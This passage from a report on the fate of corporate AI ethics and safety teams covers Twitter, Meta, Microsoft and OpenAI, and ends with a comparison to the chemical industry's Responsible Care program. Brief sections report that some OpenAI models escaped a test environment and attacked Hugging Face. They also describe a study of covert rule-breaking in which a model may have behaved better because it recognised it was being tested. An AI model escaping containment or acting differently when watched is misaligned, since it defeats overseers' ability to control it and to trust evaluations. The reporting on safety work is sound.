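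Yet the researchers found no link between party and amplification when they compared individual politicians. Both results can hold because politicians' audiences overlap. If two politicians each gain 1,000 readers, their party gains 2,000 when the readers are different people but only 1,000 when they are the same people. The far left and far right were generally amplified less than mainstream parties, contrary to a common belief about social media.

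Huszár and colleagues acknowledged limits to the study. Users with the old feed still saw posts that people with the ranked feed had shared, which probably made the measured differences too small. Twitter had also used the experiment to improve its ranking, so the system kept changing. Most importantly, the researchers could show that the right had an advantage but could not explain it.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared ranked and chronological feeds from real users. It found that right-leaning accounts may have gained visibility because they posted more agitating content or received attention from Twitter's owner, not because the algorithm favored their politics. The 2021 result therefore doesn't show that Twitter's engineers preferred conservatives.

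The team's method for measuring amplification also remained in use after the team was cut. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) adapted it to examine X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers compared the timelines of left- and right-leaning accounts with those of politically balanced accounts. The most heavily recommended users got an average boost of about 37% in left-leaning timelines and 30% in right-leaning ones. These percentages aren't comparable with the 2021 figures, which used as their baseline a random group of users kept on an unranked feed for years, something only the company can do.

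### The end of Twitter's team

Before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the ethics staff expected him to close their team and hurried to publish months of research. Business Insider, citing Wired, reported that they released a study of bias in content moderation three weeks before the takeover. One former member said publishing let them show that the research existed.

Gizmodo found that about half a dozen members of Twitter's responsible AI team posted on Twitter on November 4 that they had lost their jobs. VentureBeat reported that Twitter had dismissed the whole team, while Business Insider reported that it had dismissed all but one member. Twitter dissolved the team as part of layoffs that cut more than half of its workforce. Unlike Microsoft, it did not claim to be moving the specialists into product teams.

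Chowdhury told Wired, in remarks that the Berkman Klein Center (2023) republished, that people misread ethics work as part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific. The team's publications support her point. The team had tested users' complaint about women's bodies and found little evidence for it, and had reported that the ranking algorithm gave conservative parties more reach.

Researchers outside the company also lost contact with the people who studied Twitter's algorithm from within, and studying it themselves became much more expensive. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics pointed out that Twitter had been one of the most open platforms for academic study, and that Musk had appeared to favor more transparency before he bought it. By March 2023, prices for automated access to Twitter's data started at $42,000 a month, too much for most researchers, according to Platformer's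 news roundup.

### Meta's two teams

Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. The team's engineers and ethics researchers had evaluated civil rights and other ethical concerns on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said most of them were still at the company and now worked directly with product teams (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*).

Responsible AI, a separate team that grew out of Facebook's Society and AI Lab, focused on algorithmic bias. In 2022 Meta began to spread its members among product design groups. In March 2023 Esteban Arcaute, the director of Responsible AI, told Fortune that the work "continues to be a priority at Meta." Meta broke up the team later that year. Arcaute's statement was not necessarily wrong, since the specialists may have continued similar work elsewhere, but it is almost impossible to check without a budget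 or staff count.

Both teams count as absorbed, but outsiders know much less about what they achieved than about what Twitter's team achieved. Josh Simons, a former AI ethics researcher at Facebook, told the Financial Times that closing such teams left algorithms "at the mercy of advertising imperatives". This was a prediction, and nobody appears to have measured the effect.

Meta made its cuts partly to save money. In November 2022 the company laid off 11,000 people, including Probability, a 50-person research group with no ethics role. VentureBeat reported that Probability developed machine learning methods to make other teams more efficient. Like an ethics team, it mostly benefited other teams' products. A company can save money quickly by cutting such a group without canceling anything customers use, so the loss of an ethics team doesn't by itself prove hostility to ethics.

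Ethics staff accounted for only dozens of the tens of thousands of jobs cut across the industry, according to Information Age's summary of a Financial Times survey. Small cuts can still matter, because a single round can eliminate a team of seven. Amazon cut an ethical AI unit at Twitch, its streaming service. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority but could not specify how many of its ethics staff it had laid off.

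### One central team or specialists everywhere

Microsoft and Meta both argued that ethics specialists are more useful inside product teams. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that "a single team or a single discipline" could not meet the company's objectives. Microsoft had modeled its approach on its experience with privacy, security and accessibility, and placed people responsible for AI throughout the company.

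The best argument for this arrangement is the number of reviews. Microsoft's staff reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). If the old team of 30 had done all these reviews alone, each member would have had to finish one about every three working days. The arrangement also lets reviewers get involved early in the design.

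But the security model that Crampton cited also has strong central oversight. In its 2024 report, Microsoft described central engineering and security teams that check whether product groups follow the rules. It also recognized the need for outside judgment, writing that experts independent of the product team test generative AI applications it considers high-risk.

Specialists embedded in product groups have a conflict of interest that is hard to avoid, because their manager may want to launch a product on time and may also influence their pay and promotion. Montgomery had told the Ethics and Society team that it was moving into product groups because of pressure to release AI quickly. Crampton later presented the same move as a better way to apply the company's principles. Both reasons may have been sincere, but specialists will find it hard to delay a launch when their company moved them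 to release products faster.

Joanna Bryson, a former member of Google's short-lived advisory council, told Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, that Microsoft had embedded ethical principles across its organization when she visited several years earlier. But she thought the effort was "probably not long-term stable" without the additional central team. Meta's experience fits her concern, since the company dispersed its Responsible AI staff in 2022 and broke up the team the following year. Google also divided its central review team in 2024. Microsoft's case is less clear because it closed one central team and kept another.

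Ethics staff interviewed by Metcalf, Moss and boyd traced their jobs largely to outside pressure, which helps explain why a central ethics office matters. Such an office can bring complaints from regulators, journalists and the public to senior executives. A specialist in a product team has to persuade a manager who may hear very few of those complaints. But the interviews did not compare the two arrangements, and they took place before these closures.

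Twitter's amplification study gives a more concrete reason to have a separate team. Product engineers used the experiment to improve the feed, and ethics researchers used the same data to ask which political parties gained an advantage. A product team has little reason to spend months on that question. Embedding specialists in product teams makes sense for routine checks, but this kind of research needs people whose manager won't judge them by the next launch.

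### Responsible AI staff in 2026

Microsoft now combines the two arrangements. A council of senior executives meets every quarter, and each division has its own leaders and champions for responsible AI. The Office of Responsible AI coordinates them and handles "Sensitive Uses". These are projects that could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. One example is software that decides which patients get priority for health care.

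The Office has processed more than 1,900 of these cases since 2019. It processed over 450 in the year to June 2026, almost twice the earlier average of roughly 240 a year. More than 30% of the latest cases concerned agents, AI systems that can carry out tasks with some independence. These figures don't show how often the reviewers changed or stopped a product.

The larger total of nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews should be read with even more caution, because some of the reviews may have involved much less human judgment than the advice the Ethics and Society team gave to designers. Employees answer a short set of factual questions, and an automated process directs them to the relevant requirements. This is sensible for a minor feature, since it leaves experts more time for difficult cases.

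Microsoft has also expanded its testing. Its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, one and a half times as many as the year before. Ten outside firms helped with general testing, and another eight firms and government institutes tested for severe risks such as biological and cyber weapons. Much of this testing is meant to find ways a system could fail or help an attacker. The problem described in the Bing Image Creator memo was different, because the tool was doing what its users asked.

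Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) and its 2026 report describe the structure and training of the company's responsible AI community but do not update the total of 400 people, so readers can no longer tell from them whether the staff has kept pace with this work. The size of the comparable staff at Meta and X in 2026 is not established either.

Two changes have strengthened the position of Microsoft's embedded staff. The first is the European Union's AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned certain uses of AI, such as social scoring. Microsoft sent its engineering teams questions to identify banned uses, and experts followed up where the answers were unclear. A specialist who finds such a use can now cite a law that a product manager cannot waive. Microsoft also updated its whistleblower policy in the year before the 2026 report to cover concerns about AI, so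 employees can raise them without relying on their own manager.

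## OpenAI's 2018 Charter and the teams meant to carry it out

OpenAI gave its promises a protection that Google, Microsoft and Meta did not. It was a nonprofit, and its board had the legal power to fire the chief executive. The board did so in November 2023, but he was back within days. OpenAI has since given investors and employees most of its shares, broken up several safety teams, and published new principles that omit the Charter's most demanding promise. It still does safety research and has recently let outside evaluators work inside the company.

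### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that companies close to building AGI would race each other and skip safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with the project and start assisting it. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

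Google's promise not to build weapons put some contracts at risk. OpenAI's promise could have cost it the whole business.

| Commitment | What would break it |
|---|---|
| Stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and assist it | Continuing to compete after the trigger |
| Share safety, policy and standards research | Publishing almost none |
| Stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities | Falling far behind competitors |
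| Avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power | Hard to say, since "unduly" has no definition |
| Minimize conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit | Hard to say, since some conflicts are acceptable |

The promise to stop competing is the most specific because it includes a probability and a time limit. But someone has to judge whether a competitor is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI, and OpenAI named no person or committee to do this. The commitment to stay at the cutting edge also gives OpenAI a reason to keep competing. OpenAI argued that it could not influence AGI through policy and safety advocacy alone, so a manager who wanted to build faster could cite the Charter too.

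### The capped-profit company and Microsoft's veto

OpenAI's founders gave the nonprofit's board a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success, according to The New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. Training large models cost more than donors were likely to give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

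OpenAI's 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the cap on investors' returns as a safeguard because it would give them less reason to favor a catastrophically dangerous product. The post also listed the promise to assist other projects as a safeguard.

By then the promise may already have been weaker than it looked. Dario Amodei, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had put it at the top of a list of safety demands during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, had agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI. He told the New Yorker that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI #16* by the newsletter writer thezvi. By the New Yorker's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and made another colleague confirm it to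 Altman directly. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

Amodei left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors, so he has an interest in how the story is told. A veto over mergers also wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from lending staff or computers to another project, but it would have let an investor block a merger, the most complete form of assistance.

### The board's failed attempt to remove Altman

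The board's power depended on what its members knew. The New Yorker reported that Altman briefed them for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before a required safety review. One member, Tasha McCauley, learned of the release from an employee as she left the meeting.

In the fall of 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, compiled about 70 pages of evidence against Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The board fired Altman on November 17 and accused him of not being consistently candid, but not of violating the Charter. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and the board reinstated him within five days. Sutskever and others who had voted to fire him gave up their board seats.

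OpenAI's new board commissioned an outside investigation that cleared Altman to stay, but the investigators produced no written report, as Tech Brew noted. Altman said all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings, but a person with direct knowledge called that a lie. Without a report, outsiders can't judge whether the old board had good grounds for firing him. The old board's defeat showed that legal authority over a company has little force if the employees and investors will follow the chief executive elsewhere.

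### What regulators required in 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a business that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Investors' returns are no longer capped. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares.

The change needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. They did not object, but they obtained several conditions:

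- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not also sit on the company's board.

These conditions are stronger than the Charter because OpenAI can't drop them by publishing a new document. Their weakness is that the foundation and the company have largely the same directors. In April 2026 the New Yorker found only one foundation director who was not also on the company's board. This weakens the foundation's power to remove the company's directors, since its own directors would have to remove themselves.

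OpenAI also shortened the mission statement it files with the tax authorities. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the 2024 version is a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, with no mention of safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the removal of "safely" to the restructuring. Removing the word did not change any safety procedure, and the attorneys general later imposed more specific duties than the word had expressed.

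Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims. The jury stopped at the first question on its form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI broke its founding promises.

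### The pledge of 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which would look for ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Sutskever led it with fellow researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI wrote that it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. "Compute" means time on the specialized chips that train and run AI models. The New Yorker estimated that the promised share could have been worth more than $1 billion.

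Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%, according to six people familiar with its work. The company's quarterly budgets gave the team much less, and executives routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Four people who worked on or closely with the team later told the New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for work that made money.

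The pledge was also ambiguous. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it at the end. The reported 1% to 2% is low even if the pledge meant 5% a year. But that figure is a share of all the computing power OpenAI had at the time, while the pledge referred to what it had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled since then, 1% to 2% of the larger total would equal 2% to 4% of the July 2023 total, still less than 5%.

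OpenAI pledged the computing to a research problem over four years, so it could argue that it has until July 2027 to provide it. It does not appear to have published figures that would let outsiders check its progress. When Leike complained, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, reportedly told him that the pledge had never been realistic. Leike described the pledge to the New Yorker as "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests that it helped OpenAI keep researchers even though they did not get the promised computing.

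The team did publish some work, including a December 2023 paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI more capable than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power held back the more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team's work into its wider research. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said OpenAI would emphasize testing the models it was developing over theories about how to make future ones safe. That strategy is defensible, because testing a real model can reveal problems that nobody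 predicted, but it doesn't explain why the team had received so little of what OpenAI promised.

Fortune (2024) reported that eight more researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, had left by August. Until that May, departing employees had to sign an agreement that let OpenAI take back their shares if they criticized it. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company would fix the paperwork. The threat of losing shares helps explain why so much of the evidence about the computing pledge comes from anonymous sources.

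### The teams after Superalignment

| Team | Dates | Largest known size | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | About 25 at its end | Absorbed into other research |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Not established | Absorbed by other teams |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Six or seven | Absorbed by other teams |
| Preparedness | From 2023 | Not established | Reorganized in 2026; closure disputed |

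The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were ready for the technology it was building. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. He also wanted more freedom to publish. OpenAI said it supported his decision to continue his policy research outside the industry, and it moved his colleagues to other teams.

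A month earlier, Altman had announced the Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam. According to Data Phoenix, the team explained OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, and checked that the company's internal operations were consistent with it. This made it the team closest to the Charter. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026, Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company called the change routine and said the staff were doing similar work elsewhere, but did not say where. Achiam became "chief futurist", a role studying how AI will change the world. That may produce useful research, but it is a different task from checking OpenAI's own conduct.

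In July 2026 OpenAI put all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke was leaving after two years as head of safety systems, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader. As with Google's similar move in 2024, safety staff may gain from working closer to the model builders, but the executive who hears their objections is now partly responsible for the research those objections would delay.

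The Preparedness team ran the tests for catastrophic risks under OpenAI's safety framework. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, weeks after some of the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, pointed out that both sides describe senior staff handling separate subjects. They disagree about whether those people still form a team, which matters if a model's skills in two areas are more dangerous together than either alone.

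OpenAI's safety work continued through these changes. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, reported that a new training method had cut covert rule-breaking by one OpenAI model from 13% to 0.4% in tests. They cautioned that the model may have behaved better partly because it recognized it was being tested. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a November 2026 release called Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

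On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, had begun assessments inside the company. They are examining its safeguards, its monitoring and how well its models are aligned. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for settling disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. This access is similar to what made DeepMind's health panel useful, and in both cases the company under review chose to create the arrangement.

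### Decisions the Charter may have changed

The clearest case of OpenAI acting on the Charter came in February 2019 and required little sacrifice. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text, and it quoted the Charter's prediction that safety concerns would reduce how much it published. It released the full model nine months later, and in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) now calls the fear "a misplaced worry". Later models were also products, so secrecy about them protected the business as well as the public, and outsiders can't tell how much the Charter contributed to that secrecy.

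The promise to stop competing has never visibly taken effect. In June 2025 Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", referring to AI beyond human ability. The New Yorker suggested this was arguably the moment for OpenAI to start working with its competitors. But the promise applies only if another safety-conscious project is likely to reach AGI first, and OpenAI could answer that it was ahead.

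Anthropic is the obvious candidate for such a project, since former OpenAI employees founded it after disputes over safety. In February 2026 it refused to give the US military unrestricted access to its AI. OpenAI then signed its own agreement with the Department of War, as Desmarais (2026) recounted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Taking business that a more cautious competitor had given up is close to the behavior the Charter was meant to prevent, but it was not a clear breach, because nobody had established that Anthropic was nearer to AGI.

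On April 26, 2026, Altman published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". He did not include the Charter's commitment to stop competing. In the same post, he promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not mention this omission.

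A day later, according to Willison (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft appeared to drop a clause in their agreement that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Under that clause, classifying a system as AGI would have had a direct financial consequence.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but in its policy agenda that month, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as its guide. The company has therefore changed its promise in practice without formally withdrawing it. Cooperation among several developers and governments may suit today's industry better than a plan to help a single leader. But Altman set no probability or deadline for starting that cooperation, so an employee who thinks the time has come has no agreed test to cite.

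## What the programs that lasted had in common

Most of the ethics teams closed or moved into other departments, but a few programs carried on, most clearly Google's flood forecasting and Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and Office of Responsible AI. All three have permanent staff and regular work, but so did several teams that closed.

### Eighteen programs side by side

The table gives each program's largest known size, which may be below its true peak. It includes only one of OpenAI's safety teams and omits the Partnership on AI, which no single company ran.

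| Program | Launch | Kind | Largest known size | Fate | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: AI for Earth | 2017 | AI for good | $50 million pledged | Partly converted | 2023 to 2025 |
| Microsoft: AI for Good Lab | 2018 | AI for good | Six branches | Continued | None |
| Google: AI Impact Challenge | 2018 | AI for good | $25 million, 20 winners | Lapsed | Not announced |
| Google: flood forecasting | 2018 | AI for good | 150 countries | Continued | None |
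| IBM: Science for Social Good | 2016 | AI for good | 36 fellows by 2019 | Unclear | Not established |
| Google: AI Principles | 2018 | Ethics | Over 500 reviews in 2023 | Rewritten | February 2025 |
| Google: Responsible Innovation | 2018 | Ethics | About 30 staff | Absorbed | January 2024 |
| Google: advisory council | 2019 | Ethics | 8 members | Dissolved | April 2019 |
| DeepMind: health panel | 2016 | Ethics | 9 members | Dissolved | Announced November 2018 |
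| DeepMind: Ethics & Society | 2017 | Ethics | 8 staff at launch | Unclear | Not established |
| Axon: ethics board | 2018 | Ethics | 12 members | Absorbed by a new council | September 2022 |
| Microsoft: Office of Responsible AI | 2019 | Ethics | Not established | Continued | None |
| Microsoft: Ethics and Society | By 2020 | Ethics | About 30 staff | Absorbed; last seven posts cut | October 2022 to March 2023 |
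| Twitter: ethics team | By 2020 | Ethics | Not established | Dissolved | November 2022 |
| Meta: Responsible Innovation | Not established | Ethics | About two dozen staff | Absorbed | September 2022 |
| Meta: Responsible AI | 2018 | Ethics | Not established | Absorbed | 2023 |
| OpenAI: Charter | 2018 | Ethics | Not applicable | Rewritten in practice | April 2026 |
| OpenAI: Superalignment | 2023 | Ethics (safety research) | About 25 staff | Absorbed | May 2024 |

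Two of the five AI for good programs continued under their original purpose, but only one of the thirteen ethics programs did. Of the other fifteen programs, companies absorbed six, dissolved three, rewrote two and partly converted one. One lapsed, and the fate of two is unclear.

These counts don't show what share of all such programs survived, because the programs were chosen for their prominence. A team that has quietly reviewed products since 2018 would probably be missing. The counts also treat every program equally, so a panel of nine advisers counts as much as an office that sets rules for all of Microsoft.

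### Seven explanations

Each of the usual explanations for why programs end or survive fits at least one case and fails on another.

| Explanation | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with revenue | Google dropped its ban on weapons and later signed a Pentagon agreement | Full Fact cost Google no sales but lost its funding |
| The race to ship products after late 2022 | Microsoft closed Ethics and Society in March 2023 | Google closed its advisory council in 2019 |
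| General layoffs | Twitter cut its team along with more than half its workforce | The AI for Good Lab grew while Microsoft cut jobs elsewhere |
| Loss of a sponsor | Google split Responsible Innovation in the month its founder stepped down | The Planetary Computer kept growing after its first leader left |
| A change in politics | Google cut Full Fact's funding in 2025, which the charity blames on politics | Meta closed Responsible Innovation in 2022 |
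| Planned expiry | The AI Impact Challenge was a single competition with a fixed budget | Superalignment had a four-year plan and lasted ten months |
| An experiment becoming routine | Flood forecasting grew from a pilot into a worldwide service | Nobody at Twitter visibly took over its team's research |

The best explanation for why the AI for good programs did better is that they rarely interfered with sales. But Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI reviews products the company wants to sell, and the office's caseload has grown. Google Cloud's committee also refused a credit scoring deal. Companies seem willing to lose an occasional sale to avoid a scandal or a lawsuit, but much less willing to give up a market they consider strategic.

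The AI race may have sped up the closures, but it can't explain the early ones. Companies absorbed or dissolved nine of the bodies in the table, five of them before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Microsoft had also made most of its cuts to Ethics and Society by then, though it was already under pressure to release OpenAI's models.

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, makes the fullest case that competition weakened ethics review, using public documents from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company keeps its ethics reviewers but they lose influence over decisions. For example, shorter schedules leave less time for review, and responsibility gets divided among legal, security and product staff. This describes several of the cases well. But all four companies faced intense competition, so the study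 can't show whether reviewers would have kept their influence without it.

A sponsor matters because ethics staff usually have little authority. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. One said that sometimes no vice president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch. Reorganizations also broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on. An intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects people had already tried. However, a leader's departure can be a symptom of a program's decline. Jan Leike left OpenAI after his team had struggled to get computing power.

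Political change came too late to explain most of the closures. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the commitments that Meta and six other companies made in July 2023, which included a promise to empower their trust and safety teams. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that year.

No single cause explains all eighteen cases, but the programs that lasted all help the company do something it would want to do anyway. Google's flood warnings improve Search and Maps, the AI for Good Lab supplies research that Microsoft uses in its dealings with governments, and Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI helps it comply with the law. This pattern would have been harder to predict in 2018 than it is to see now, since Twitter's team also improved a product and Twitter still closed the team.

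### Decoupling and ethics washing

Sociologists call it decoupling when an organization displays a formal structure that has little effect on what it does. The idea goes back to John Meyer and Brian Rowan in 1977. Ali and colleagues illustrate it with a school principal who introduces a plan for better teaching but rarely visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it.

Decoupling can occur between a policy and what staff do, or between what staff do and the intended result. The first happened when OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the company's computing power and reportedly delivered far less. The second is harder to detect because staff follow the policy faithfully. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, for example, clearly carries out its reviews, but the number of cases doesn't show how much harm the reviews prevented.

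AI for good programs can have the same problem. Most projects in the partnerships that Lin and colleagues studied never reached real-world use.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) applies the term "ethics washing" to cases in which ethics becomes a "reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) distinguishes it from genuine ethics by whether a company turns its principles into regular practice. By that test, Google's early reviews were more than washing. Google refused a credit scoring deal in October 2020, and the public learned of it about a year later. A company that wanted only good publicity would have announced the refusal at once.

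Decoupling can happen without intent to deceive. The ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study found most product teams friendly, but those teams had launch dates to meet, and managers judged them on measures such as revenue and monthly users. When ethics workers recommended tests for bias, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and there was often no agreed answer. One director said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticized the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

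Ethics workers adapted to these conditions. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, found the same strategy in interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics in the industry. The interviewees' recommendations were accepted most easily when they could present them as a matter of product quality or legal compliance. Microsoft's ethics team similarly warned that Bing Image Creator could damage the brand.

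This strategy produces changes, but it leaves little room to argue that a profitable, legal and well-made product is still wrong. A face recognition system that works equally well on everyone may be a better product, but some people will still object to the police using it. Ali and colleagues rejected a simple ethics washing explanation because some of the workers did get products changed. But their evidence comes mainly from people who had chosen this work, and many of the more than 150 people they contacted declined to take part, some because of nondisclosure agreements.

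### What the early teams left behind

The opposing view is that the early programs should be judged by the people they trained and the methods they introduced, even if the teams closed. The best evidence for this view is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, that interviewed, surveyed or otherwise worked with people in the AI industry.

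In the early studies, testing for bias depended on individual enthusiasts. Some developers found problems by accident or started tests after a casual conversation at work. Studies published since 2023 more often describe regular procedures and dedicated jobs. At some companies, documenting a model's performance well now counts toward an employee's own targets.

The programs' free tools and manuals have spread too, and engineers can keep using them after the teams that wrote them have gone. Microsoft released Fairlearn, IBM released AIF360 and Google released the What-If Tool, all software for finding bias or explaining a model's decisions. Few practitioners in these studies were familiar with such software before 2022, but by 2023 many were adapting it for their own work. Practitioners also said that Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, a design manual, had shown them risks to customers that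 they had overlooked.

Most of this evidence compares different people at different times, so some of the improvement may reflect who took part. One study avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They felt that their field now took AI ethics more seriously, but these were their own impressions. Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field well but also have an interest in how it looks.

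The review doesn't prove that the early teams caused the change, either. Practitioners in Europe often traced their knowledge to privacy law. More than 120 of the studies, including recent ones, found that companies gave responsible AI less support than other AI work. Practitioners had too little time for thorough tests and feared their work was becoming a box-checking exercise. The methods spread and stayed in use after many of the teams were gone, but the authority to delay a product did not spread with them.

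### The chemical industry's experience

None of these studies measured whether companies with ethics programs caused less harm than companies without them. Economists have made that comparison for an older voluntary program, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care.

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that such codes arise in industries the public does not trust to control themselves. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

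Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled no company for failing.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program worked. They used emissions reports, required by federal law since 1987, from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Their data ran up to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members at any one time, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

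The economists weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They based the weights on the smallest spill that a company must report. That is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so each pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a facility, given its number of employees and what it made, and compared its actual emissions with that estimate to see how clean it was for its type.

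Members were dirtier than comparable companies from the start, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked at changes within each company over time, so they concluded only that members had not improved faster. Because the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period, members could have pointed to impressive progress that had little to do with the program.

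The method had weaknesses. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that few plants changed their membership status, which made the comparison over time imprecise. Companies also chose whether to join, so if those with the most difficult pollution problems joined to get help, the program would look worse than it was.

To deal with this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used pressures on a company's other plants to predict whether the company would join. For instance, political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join without directly changing pollution at its plant in Louisiana. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found no reduction in pollution relative to output, which they measured roughly by number of employees. In some of their estimates, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7% to 9%. But members appear to have had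 fewer accidents in these years, so the program may have done more for safety than for pollution.

### Outside certification

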